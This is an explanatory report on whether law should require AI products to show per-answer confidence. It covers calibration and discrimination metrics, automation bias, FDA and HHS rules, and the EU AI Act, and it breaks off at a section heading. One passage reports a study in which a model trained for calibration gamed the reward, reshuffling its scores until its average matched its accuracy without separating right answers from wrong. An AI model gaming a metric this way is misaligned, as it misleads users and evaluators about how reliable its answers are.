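# Should regulators require AI products to display their own confidence to users?

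## What it means for a machine to state its confidence

Some AI products can estimate how likely each of their answers is to be right. This estimate is a confidence score, and a confidence display is any way of showing it to the user, such as a percentage, a word like "likely", a colour or a warning. A regulator could require such a display for all AI products or only for those whose mistakes do the most harm.

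Suppose an elderly woman who takes eleven drugs has just learned that her kidneys are working less well. She asks a chatbot whether to lower the dose of one of the drugs. The chatbot names a new dose and displays "85% confident" below it. Should the law require the chatbot to display its confidence?

The screen resembles one that Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed to eight American chatbot users. It contained a mock conversation about a medication's side effects, and in one version the first reply was marked 85% and the second 30%. They also surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 42% for role-play and games. This shows some stated demand for the mark.

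The dosage question is realistic too. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether the doses on 100 geriatric patients' medication lists suited each patient's kidney function. They scored 1,600 answers and found that, for three of the four chatbots, quality fell as kidney function worsened. They collected the answers in October 2024 from models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. But the same chatbot gave better answers for some patients than for others, and a patient looking at one answer could not tell whether it was one of the better ones.

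### What the 85% is and is not

The 85% is an estimate of the chance that this dose is right for this patient. Developers can get such a number by prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two methods. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought the number meant the share of the reply that was accurate, rather than the chance that the answer was right.

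A product's overall accuracy is different from its confidence in a particular answer, though both can be written as a percentage. A company might report that its chatbot gets 85% of dosing questions right on some test. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that such a figure offers users broad guidance but doesn't show how reliable an individual prediction is. A question about a woman with failing kidneys and a long list of drugs may well be one that the chatbot tends to get wrong.

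Confidence is harder to define for risk scores, because their output is itself a probability. Doctors in the UK use a tool called QRISK3 to estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. If it returns 12%, the tool's confidence is how certain that estimate is, and a patient who stays healthy for the ten years has not proved the estimate wrong. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range means high risk. With an interval from about 8% to 89%, the doctor would have reason to doubt whether the estimate could guide a decision at all. Riley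 and colleagues want clinical prediction models to indicate this uncertainty, but they do not recommend that doctors pass it on to every patient by default.

The distinction is harder to draw in products that turn a probability into a label. Software that puts the chance of melanoma at 15% and prints "not melanoma" could accurately add "85% confident". But a screening tool may deliberately flag everyone above 5%, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Printing "6% confident" beside its flag would make a product that works as intended look faulty. A rule's wording has to separate these cases. Every risk calculator, even an inaccurate one, would already satisfy a rule that only required showing "a probability".

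AI companies also give general notices that AI can make mistakes. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, for example, warns that the chatbot can produce incorrect or misleading outputs and may express high confidence in a wrong answer. Such notices have become rare within the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of language models' responses to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% by 2025, and recommends making disclaimers a non-optional feature. There may be good reasons to do so, but a notice that appears in the same words under every answer cannot help anyone decide which answers to check.

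### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score needs two properties to be useful, and a product can have either one without the other. In a hypothetical example, products A and B give the same 1,000 answers to the same questions, and 750 of the answers are right, but the two products assign them different confidence scores.

| Product | Mark on the answer | Number of answers | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
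|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| A | 60% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| B | 75% | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers marked 80%, 80% should be right. Both products meet this standard perfectly. The usual measure of how far a product falls short is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving each band a weight proportional to the number of answers in it:

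$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $B$ the number of bands, $n_b$ the number of answers in band $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence. For A the sum is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. For B it is |0.75 − 0.75| = 0. If the maker of A inflated its stated confidence from 90% to 95% and from 60% to 80%, the error would rise to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125.

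Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. One common measure, called AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half. Of A's 750 right answers, 60% have the 90% score and 40% have the 60% score. Of its 250 wrong answers, 20% have the higher score and 80% the lower. The right answer therefore has the higher score with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two tie with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, which adds 0.22, so A's total is 0.70. For B every pair is a tie, so its total is 0.50, the same as chance.

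A pharmacist with time to check 500 of the 1,000 answers would, with product A, check the ones marked 60% and find 200 of the 250 errors. Product B's marks don't help the pharmacist choose, so checking 500 answers would turn up about 125 errors. B's mark amounts to a general notice with a number in it. It is also misleading in a way that the calibration error does not measure. Half of B's answers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, so "75%" is correct on average but too low for the first half and too high for the second.

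Real systems can drift toward product B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a constant score equal to overall accuracy gives zero calibration error while treating right and wrong answers alike. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for matching its stated confidence to its correctness. Calibration error fell, but discrimination did not improve. The model had only changed how often it gave each of a few common scores, until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A regulator who tested only calibration would reward a model for this kind of adjustment.

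*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less extreme case. It compares the model's stated confidence, a consensus measure drawn from its behaviour and a signal from inside the network. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet the behavioural signal had more than double the stated one's resolution, which is another measure of discrimination. The comparison is a little loose because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, but a gap of that size is a reason not to rely on calibration error alone.

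The calibration error has other weaknesses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that it depends on how many bands the evaluator chooses. Suppose product A reversed its marks, putting 60% on the better answers and 90% on the worse. With a band for each mark, the error is 0.30. With a single band, average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. Any legal limit on calibration error would therefore have to fix the bands as well. The paper also points out that uniformly high confidence can look good when accuracy is high. For example, a product that is right 97 times in 100 and marks every answer 99% has an error of only 0.02, even though its marks don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

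Calibration matters as well as discrimination. The inflated version of product A, with its 95% and 80% marks, still scores 0.70 for discrimination because the order of the answers has not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for this reason that ranking measures are less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. How much this matters probably depends on the user. A pharmacist who sees hundreds of answers a week can learn that 80% is a low mark for this product. The woman with the dosage question sees one answer and has nothing to rank it against, so if the screen shows 80% when the true figure is 60%, the display misleads her. She needs a score with both properties. Calibration is usually easier to supply. According to Li and Steyvers, developers can often correct it after training by rescaling the scores, whereas better discrimination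 typically requires changes to the model or its training.

### Relying too much and too little

A confidence display matters only if it changes what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice and defines two errors: over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Both are behaviours. The review treats trust separately, as an attitude, because someone can distrust a system and still have to use it.

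*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of over-reliance, which counts a case only if the person first gave the right answer alone, then saw wrong advice and switched. This isolates the harm the advice caused, but it leaves out people who, like the woman with the dosage question, had no answer of their own before they asked. Such people are surely a large share of chatbot users. Over-reliance rates from studies that define the term differently are therefore not comparable.

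Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats appropriate reliance as avoiding both. In the example above, a user who accepts all 1,000 answers over-relies 250 times and never under-relies. A user of product A who accepts the answers marked 90% and rejects those marked 60% over-relies only 50 times but under-relies 300 times, making 350 errors instead of 250. When a product is mostly accurate, a low mark is a reason to check the answer, and it helps only users who can check or who already have a better answer. A study of over-reliance therefore needs to report under-reliance too.

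Automation bias is people's propensity to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, as defined in January 2026 guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices. The FDA distinguishes between errors of commission, in which a doctor follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which the doctor fails to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, when there is too little time to consider other information. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, similarly refers to the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

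Errors of omission limit what a confidence display could do, because the score attaches to an output. If the software misses a dangerous drug interaction and shows nothing, there is no output to score, unless the product also gives a score for having found nothing. People can also rely on software too little, for reasons that include faith in their own ability and a general aversion to algorithms. A display full of low scores could strengthen these tendencies as easily as it corrects automation bias.

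### What a regulator has to settle

Anyone deciding whether to require the line under the dosage answer first needs to know what existing rules already demand of medical software in the United States, AI systems under the EU's AI Act, and automated equipment in aircraft. They also need to know whether anyone can test that a product's 85% is accurate, and for whose questions. Even an accurate score may not change a decision, so the regulator must also ask under what conditions it can improve one. Experiments can then test whether people use the score well, first with ordinary users and then with clinicians and pilots, whose training and working conditions are different. The answers affect the form of the display, since a percentage may work differently from a word, a warning or a list of possible answers. They also affect the drafting, because the requirement needs wording that product B's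 uniform 75% would fail, and an inspector needs a way to detect that failure. The regulator can then decide whether a mandate would prevent enough harm to justify its costs and the new mistakes it might cause.

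## What US rules on medical software ask for

The United States has no general rule that medical software must show how confident it is in each output, though three sets of federal rules come close. A 2016 statute exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA oversees the software that does not qualify. A separate rule on electronic health records requires developers to disclose information about the predictive models they supply. Most of this information describes the product as a whole, so it stays the same from one patient to the next.

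### Disclosure in exchange for exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January and made a minor correction to the passages on time-critical decisions. The document is guidance, so "should" marks a recommendation, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

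Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's lab results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
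4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads CT scans is a device no matter how much its maker discloses. For software that meets Criteria 1 to 3, a developer can avoid device regulation by explaining the product well enough. This is weaker than a mandate, because a developer can keep the workings secret and accept regulation, but it gives companies a commercial reason to disclose.

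For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. It should list the inputs the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain them and how good the data must be. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This description should cover the general method, the data used, with enough detail for doctors to judge whether it represents their own patients, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance is untested or highly variable.

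A developer could put all of that in a manual, but the FDA also recommends that each output come with relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software suggests follow-up for a patient with chronic lung disease based on average daily steps, and points out limitations such as days with no step data or large swings between days.

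These flags are the closest the FDA comes to recommending a confidence display. They give the doctor a reason for doubt but no estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. A recommendation based on a complete record can still be wrong, and a missing lab value may make no difference. But a flag has practical advantages over a percentage, because a doctor who sees that a potassium result is missing can order the test, and an inspector can delete the result from a test record and check whether the flag appears.

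The FDA's guidance does not recommend a confidence score for each output, either in its advice on Criterion 4 or elsewhere. One of its example programs estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant, but that probability is the output itself, as with the QRISK3 calculator. Another ranks chemotherapy drugs and summarises the strength of each clinical study behind the list, but does not grade its own ranking.

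One of the FDA's examples of failure is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the tool still fails Criterion 4 because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation. The FDA does not list the lack of a confidence score among the defects.

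A score alone would probably not satisfy Criterion 4 either. The statute requires that a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, and "85% confident" doesn't give that basis. A high score might even encourage doctors to rely primarily on the software if they accept it without reading further, which is a question for the experiments with clinicians. The guidance doesn't stop developers from adding a score, though the FDA advises them to avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first.

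### Why urgent software does not qualify

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet Criterion 4, however well the developer documents it. Its reason is automation bias, which it expects to be worse in an emergency. The exemption is for software that doctors do not primarily rely on, and a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation, even when the software provides it. The FDA therefore considers a program that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's records and raises an alarm to be a device.

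The FDA cites a single 2004 conference paper, by M. L. Cummings, for its claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. The claim is plausible, but one paper is weak support for a distinction between urgent and non-urgent software that decides which products the agency reviews. The distinction predates the current guidance. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 version discussed automation bias under Criterion 3. They think the move to Criterion 4 has no practical effect, since urgent software already counted as a device.

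Supporters of confidence displays could argue that a score is most useful where independent review is impossible, because a doctor with thirty seconds can take in a number or a colour but cannot read a validation summary. The score would have to be accurate, and the doctor would have to respond to it sensibly. The FDA examines urgent software itself instead of depending on the user to catch its mistakes.

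### Risk scores and the 24-hour line

In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software that gave a risk probability or score for a specific disease as providing a specific diagnostic output, so the software failed Criterion 3. A program that gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses might have been exempt, while the same program with a probability beside each disease might have counted as a device. On its face, this gave developers who wanted to avoid regulation a reason to leave out the kind of figure that a confidence mandate would require.

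The FDA dropped that sentence in 2026, without accepting that risk scores meet Criterion 3. It says it will use "enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software. Its examples include several risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the result for developers is the same as an exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw its discretion.

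The FDA's examples come in pairs, in which a change to the software brings it back under oversight:

| Software for clinicians | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event within the next 24 hours |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death and complications at 90 days and one year, for planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
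| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute pain after trauma |

The two cardiovascular examples can use identical inputs and differ only in time frame. A doctor who learns that a patient has a raised long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask about smoking again and discuss treatment at the next visit. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide immediately whether to act on the prediction. Software that makes the long-term prediction also falls under oversight if it uses genomic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

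The FDA does not say where the boundary lies between "future" and "24 hours", a problem Gonzalez and Newberger raise. A developer whose software predicts events within 30 days would have to guess or ask the FDA.

None of these examples includes a recommendation to show how certain the risk estimate is, for instance with an interval like the one around the CRASH calculator's 59%. The FDA does not review software covered by its discretion before sale, so it does not check by then that the estimates are well calibrated. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency's past oversight of low-risk software was sometimes too conservative, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly.

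### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. A program that gives the same recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device. For example, the FDA says that software that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose fails Criterion 3 because it is not for a professional, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some patient software, so device status does not always lead to review.

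A product sold to tell patients how to adjust their doses would therefore be a device. The chatbot that answered the woman with eleven drugs is harder to classify, because the legal definition depends on a product's intended use, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say that it does not intend the product for medical treatment. None of the examples in the guidance is a general-purpose chatbot.

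In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the proposed approach as "competency-based" in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely. The discussion paper is not binding, so the woman's chatbot does not yet have to meet any requirements under it.

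### What the FDA wants to know about a device's uncertainty

The FDA's most detailed statement on software that does count as a device is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025. It sets out what a company should submit when it seeks permission to sell an AI device. The FDA still marked it as a draft in July 2026, and an agenda from the agency's device centre puts the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI.

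Much of the draft's material on uncertainty is for the FDA's reviewers. The agency wants information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs to help reviewers interpret them, and it suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility. In a repeatability study, the company measures the same patient several times with the same operator and device. In a reproducibility study, it changes the operator or the device. Both studies show whether the output is stable but not whether it is correct, since a device can give the same wrong answer every time.

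The draft also covers calibration and discrimination, the two properties that a confidence score needs. It says companies should explain any calibration of the model's output. For a device that gives a continuous risk score, the FDA lists calibration plots, which compare predicted with observed risk, and ROC curves, which are used to calculate AUROC, a measure of discrimination. A reviewer could therefore see good evidence about a score that the device never shows to users.

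Companies should describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable, in the public summary of each submission. The phrase could mean the confidence of each prediction or the margin of error around the product's average accuracy. The draft's sample summary includes only the margin of error, which suggests that a company could follow the recommendation without calculating a score for individual outputs.

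The labelling users get should explain what the output means, how well the device performs overall and in important subgroups, and what its known limitations are. It should also explain any extra metrics or visualisations that add context to an output. A company that chose to display confidence would have to explain the display, but the FDA does not recommend that it have one. The agency cautions that additional information can detract from understanding, and that poorly designed explanatory tools and visualisations could "significantly mislead users". It advises companies to test such features on the people who will use them. That advice counts against requiring an untested display on every product, but it is compatible with a mandate that also requires testing.

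### The missing number in the FDA's own example

The draft ends with a sample summary for an imaginary product that analyses a ten-second heart tracing to screen for "Disease X". The software gives the doctor one of three messages: the disease is present and further evaluation is advised, the disease is not likely, or the tracing failed a quality check.

In the imaginary validation study, 5,000 of 25,000 patients have the disease. The software flags 4,200 of them, along with 3,400 healthy patients. When it reports that Disease X is present, it is right in 4,200 of 7,600 cases, or 55%. When it reports that the disease is not likely, it is right in 16,600 of 17,400 cases, or 95%. The doctor can find both percentages in the public summary, but the on-screen message, "Presence of Disease X", includes neither.

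This does not make the product defective. It is a screening tool, its message tells the doctor to investigate further, and the study's target was only a lower limit of at least 50% for the 55% figure. Still, the sample summary warns that gaps in information may lead to over-reliance on the output. It lists testing and labelling as measures against the product's risks, but not a confidence display.

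Copying the 55% onto the screen would help, but only up to a point. The figure depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 5% of patients have Disease X and the software detects it equally well, a positive message would be right only about 21% of the time:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.84}{0.05 \times 0.84 + 0.95 \times 0.17} \approx 0.21$$

The 0.84 is the share of sick patients the software flags, and the 0.17 is the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake. The 55% is an average over all positive results. Screening software of this kind usually compares a score with a threshold, so a patient just over the threshold gets the same message as one far above it. A confidence score for each patient could show the difference.

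Some industry advisers already go further than the draft. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, expects manufacturers to consider displaying confidence levels and requiring users to "check the AI's work" when confidence falls below a threshold.

The quality check in the example can also make a product look more accurate by rejecting difficult cases. The FDA describes two imaginary phone apps that detect skin disease using the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. If many of those photographs are simply hard to classify, that app will score better without being any better at diagnosis. For example, if it received 1,000 photographs, rejected 200 and classified 760 of the other 800 correctly, its reported accuracy would be 95%. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating accuracy as if the device had got all of them wrong, which here gives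 76%. A regulator would need a similar check for any product that showed a confidence score only when the score was high.

### Binding conditions for particular devices

Guidance is not binding, but the FDA can also impose legal requirements on a single type of device. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. For Class II, the middle class, it can set "special controls" that every product of a given type must meet. In September 2026, the agency put AI software that flags possible cardiovascular conditions in Class II (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*).

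Two older classifications show how special controls can address reliability. One covers software that records and analyses heart tracings for consumers, such as the ECG apps on smartwatches (21 CFR 870.2345). Its maker must test the detection algorithm clinically and show through user testing that people interpret the output correctly and understand when to seek medical care. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may not perform as expected. The other classification covers software that predicts cardiovascular events from sensor data (21 CFR 870.2210). Its labelling must warn about factors that can affect the readings and explain that the output supplements the patient's other vital signs and information.

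Neither classification requires a confidence score for each output. But the smartwatch rule is a useful precedent for a mandate, because it requires the company to prove that users understand what they see. A regulator could demand the same proof for a confidence display and let the developer choose whether to use a percentage, a word or a colour.

### Facts about the model in health records

The remaining federal rule applies to electronic health record software, which often includes predictive models, such as ones that warn of possible sepsis. The health IT office of the US Department of Health and Human Services certifies this software. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified products to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive models that the developer supplies. Developers had to comply by the start of 2025.

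HTI-1 lists 31 of these attributes. They include the model's purpose, the patients it is for, uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, its performance in tests, any external validation, and the schedule for updates. People in the field often call such a list a model card or compare it to a nutrition label. For a model that a hospital builds itself or obtains elsewhere, the records software only has to let the hospital enter this information.

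The attributes describe the model as a whole, so, like an overall accuracy figure, they don't show how reliable a particular output is. A doctor could look up how well a sepsis model performed at other hospitals, but not whether a particular alert is doubtful. The attributes would still be useful for a confidence mandate, because someone who sees "85%" needs to know which patients the developer tested that figure on.

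In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the model-card requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, is part of a broader plan to reduce the burden of certification, and the office took comments until late February 2026. HTI-1's requirements remain law until a final rule removes them, so anyone planning to build on them would need to check whether the office has issued one. If the requirements are removed, doctors who use exempt software would depend mainly on what its developer discloses to meet Criterion 4.

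## What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not expressly require any product to show how confident it is in an output. The closest requirements are in four articles. Articles 13, 14 and 15 deal with transparency, human oversight and accuracy, and they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 50 covers many more products, but it mainly requires that people know they are dealing with AI.

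A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that needs a safety assessment under other EU laws listed in Annex I. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer, is a deployer.

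The woman who asked a chatbot about her medicine is not a deployer, because the definition leaves out personal, non-professional use. Articles 13 and 15 would therefore not entitle her to any information, even if her chatbot counted as high-risk. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, notes that Article 13 does not mention end users, though the article should help staff who use a system on the deployer's behalf.

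| Article | Who must be told | What | When | System or single output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | How to interpret the output, how accurate the system is and what its limits are | In instructions that come with the system, and through its design | Mainly the system, arguably also single outputs |
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Its limits, the risk of automation bias, and how to interpret and override outputs | While the system is in use | Both |
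| 15 | The deployer | Accuracy levels and the metrics behind them | In the instructions | The system |
| 50 | Anyone who interacts with the AI directly | That it is AI | By the first interaction | The system |

Article 50 is the only one of the four that would clearly help the woman if she lived in the EU, and it would help very little. According to *EU AI Act transparency guidelines issued*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider need not tell people they are dealing with AI if that is already obvious. If the chatbot does tell her it is AI, the notice will be the same whether the dose is right or wrong.

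Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The Commission acknowledged in its draft guidelines that no single technique can reliably mark every kind of content, and a lawyer at Pinsent Masons called the duty "inherently theoretical for now". A confidence mandate could have the same problem if it covered products whose developers cannot yet produce an accurate score.

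Under Article 15, providers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy levels and "relevant accuracy metrics" in its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article does not name the metrics, so a provider whose product displays confidence scores could declare how well they are calibrated, or only the share of outputs that were right. CERRE suggests agreeing on metrics and test sets for each field. It also proposes that a system should normally be at least as accurate as the average human at the same task, or as a better non-AI tool already in use.

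### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected.

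The new dates are in Article 113. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, gives them as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those for employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates.

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaking any of these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. An inspector can easily check whether a manual states an accuracy level, but fining a provider for hiding a confidence score would be much harder because it is unclear whether Article 13 ever requires one.

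### Does "interpret" imply a confidence score?

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". One could read this as requiring a provider to show a confidence score if its system has one, or as requiring only good documentation.

Some of the wording supports showing the score. The duty concerns how providers design and develop the system, and the article deals with the instructions in a separate paragraph, so a manual alone seems to meet only part of the duty. The instructions must also describe the "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation" of outputs, which suggests that the drafters expected the product itself to include some help with interpretation. Using an output appropriately also includes deciding whether to check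 it. If product A from the earlier example hid its 90% and 60% marks, a pharmacist would not know which answers to check first.

The best textual argument for documentation is the list of what the instructions must contain. The list includes accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, but not confidence in single outputs. The closest item is the system's capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". That item begins with "where applicable", so the drafters apparently accepted that some systems would have no such capability. If a system does have it, the instructions only have to describe it.

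CERRE favours documentation. It concludes that information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally also satisfy the requirement on interpreting outputs, and it suggests building the instructions around model cards. It would require more only in fields where an analysis shows the need, either models that people can understand directly or techniques that explain an output afterwards. One reason is that models simple enough for people to follow often predict less accurately. This is a fair objection to requiring simpler models, but a weaker one to requiring a confidence score, which a developer can often add without simplifying the model.

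Documentation is probably enough to satisfy the Act generally. If legislators had wanted every hiring tool and medical device to display a confidence score, they would likely have said so instead of leaving providers to infer it from the word "interpret". The argument for a display is strongest when a provider has tested a score, knows that it separates good outputs from bad ones, and still hides it from users.

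A provider could avoid even a duty limited to existing scores by never developing a score, much as the FDA's 2022 guidance gave developers a reason to leave out risk probabilities. It is also unclear when a score "exists", because many models calculate some probability internally. Displaying that probability without testing it could make the output harder to interpret correctly.

### What the people overseeing a system need

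Article 14 comes closer to addressing individual outputs. The provider must enable the staff who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly and to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or reverse it. Average accuracy is a poor basis for that decision because it is the same for every output. A confidence score would help, but so might an explanation or a warning about missing data. The article does not specify which of these to provide, and its requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

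Its wording on automation bias is also weaker than it may seem. Staff must be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider could plausibly meet this with a page of training material, even if it doesn't change how anyone uses the outputs.

The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The drafters required these human checks as a firm safeguard against individual errors and did not mention a confidence score.

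### Guidelines and draft standards

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists forthcoming guidelines on parts of Articles 8, 9 and 17, including risk and quality management. Neither set covers what is needed to interpret an output.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published non-binding guides that go into more detail. Its transparency guide lists ten measures for meeting Article 13, including reporting accuracy metrics, adapting the language to the reader, and providing counterfactuals, which explain what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. None of the ten measures is a confidence score for each output.

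One of the guide's examples comes close to a confidence display. A smart insulin pump raises an alarm when a patient's next dose differs from the usual one despite similar blood readings. The doctor then contacts the patient and the provider. The alarm concerns a single dose, and the doctor learns of it in time to act. Like the FDA's flags for missing data, it gives a reason for doubt but no probability.

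For automation bias, AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error mode" to test how much people trust the system. The provider could have the software make deliberate mistakes so the deployer can see whether staff catch them. This would measure over-reliance directly, which neither a manual nor a score does. To detect under-reliance, the deployer would also have to count how often staff reject correct outputs.

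European standards will probably matter more than these guides. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft on human oversight, which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. It has a clause on "testing for automation bias", which sounds more demanding than the Act's "remain aware", and another on "output interpretation support" for the people who oversee the system. The draft also includes alerts that prompt a person to intervene, and a low confidence score could be one such alert.

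Transparency will have its own standard, and DIN lists the draft for January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a catalogue of standards, describes the standard as not specific to any sector. A standard that must suit both exam-marking software and medical scanners is unlikely to prescribe one form of confidence display. Aviation may get more specific rules, since the EU's aviation safety agency has made its own proposals under the Act.

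Separately, BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* sets out the scope of a proposed international standard on methods for estimating uncertainty. The standard could help providers calculate a score, but it would not by itself require them to show one.

### The older rule for measuring devices

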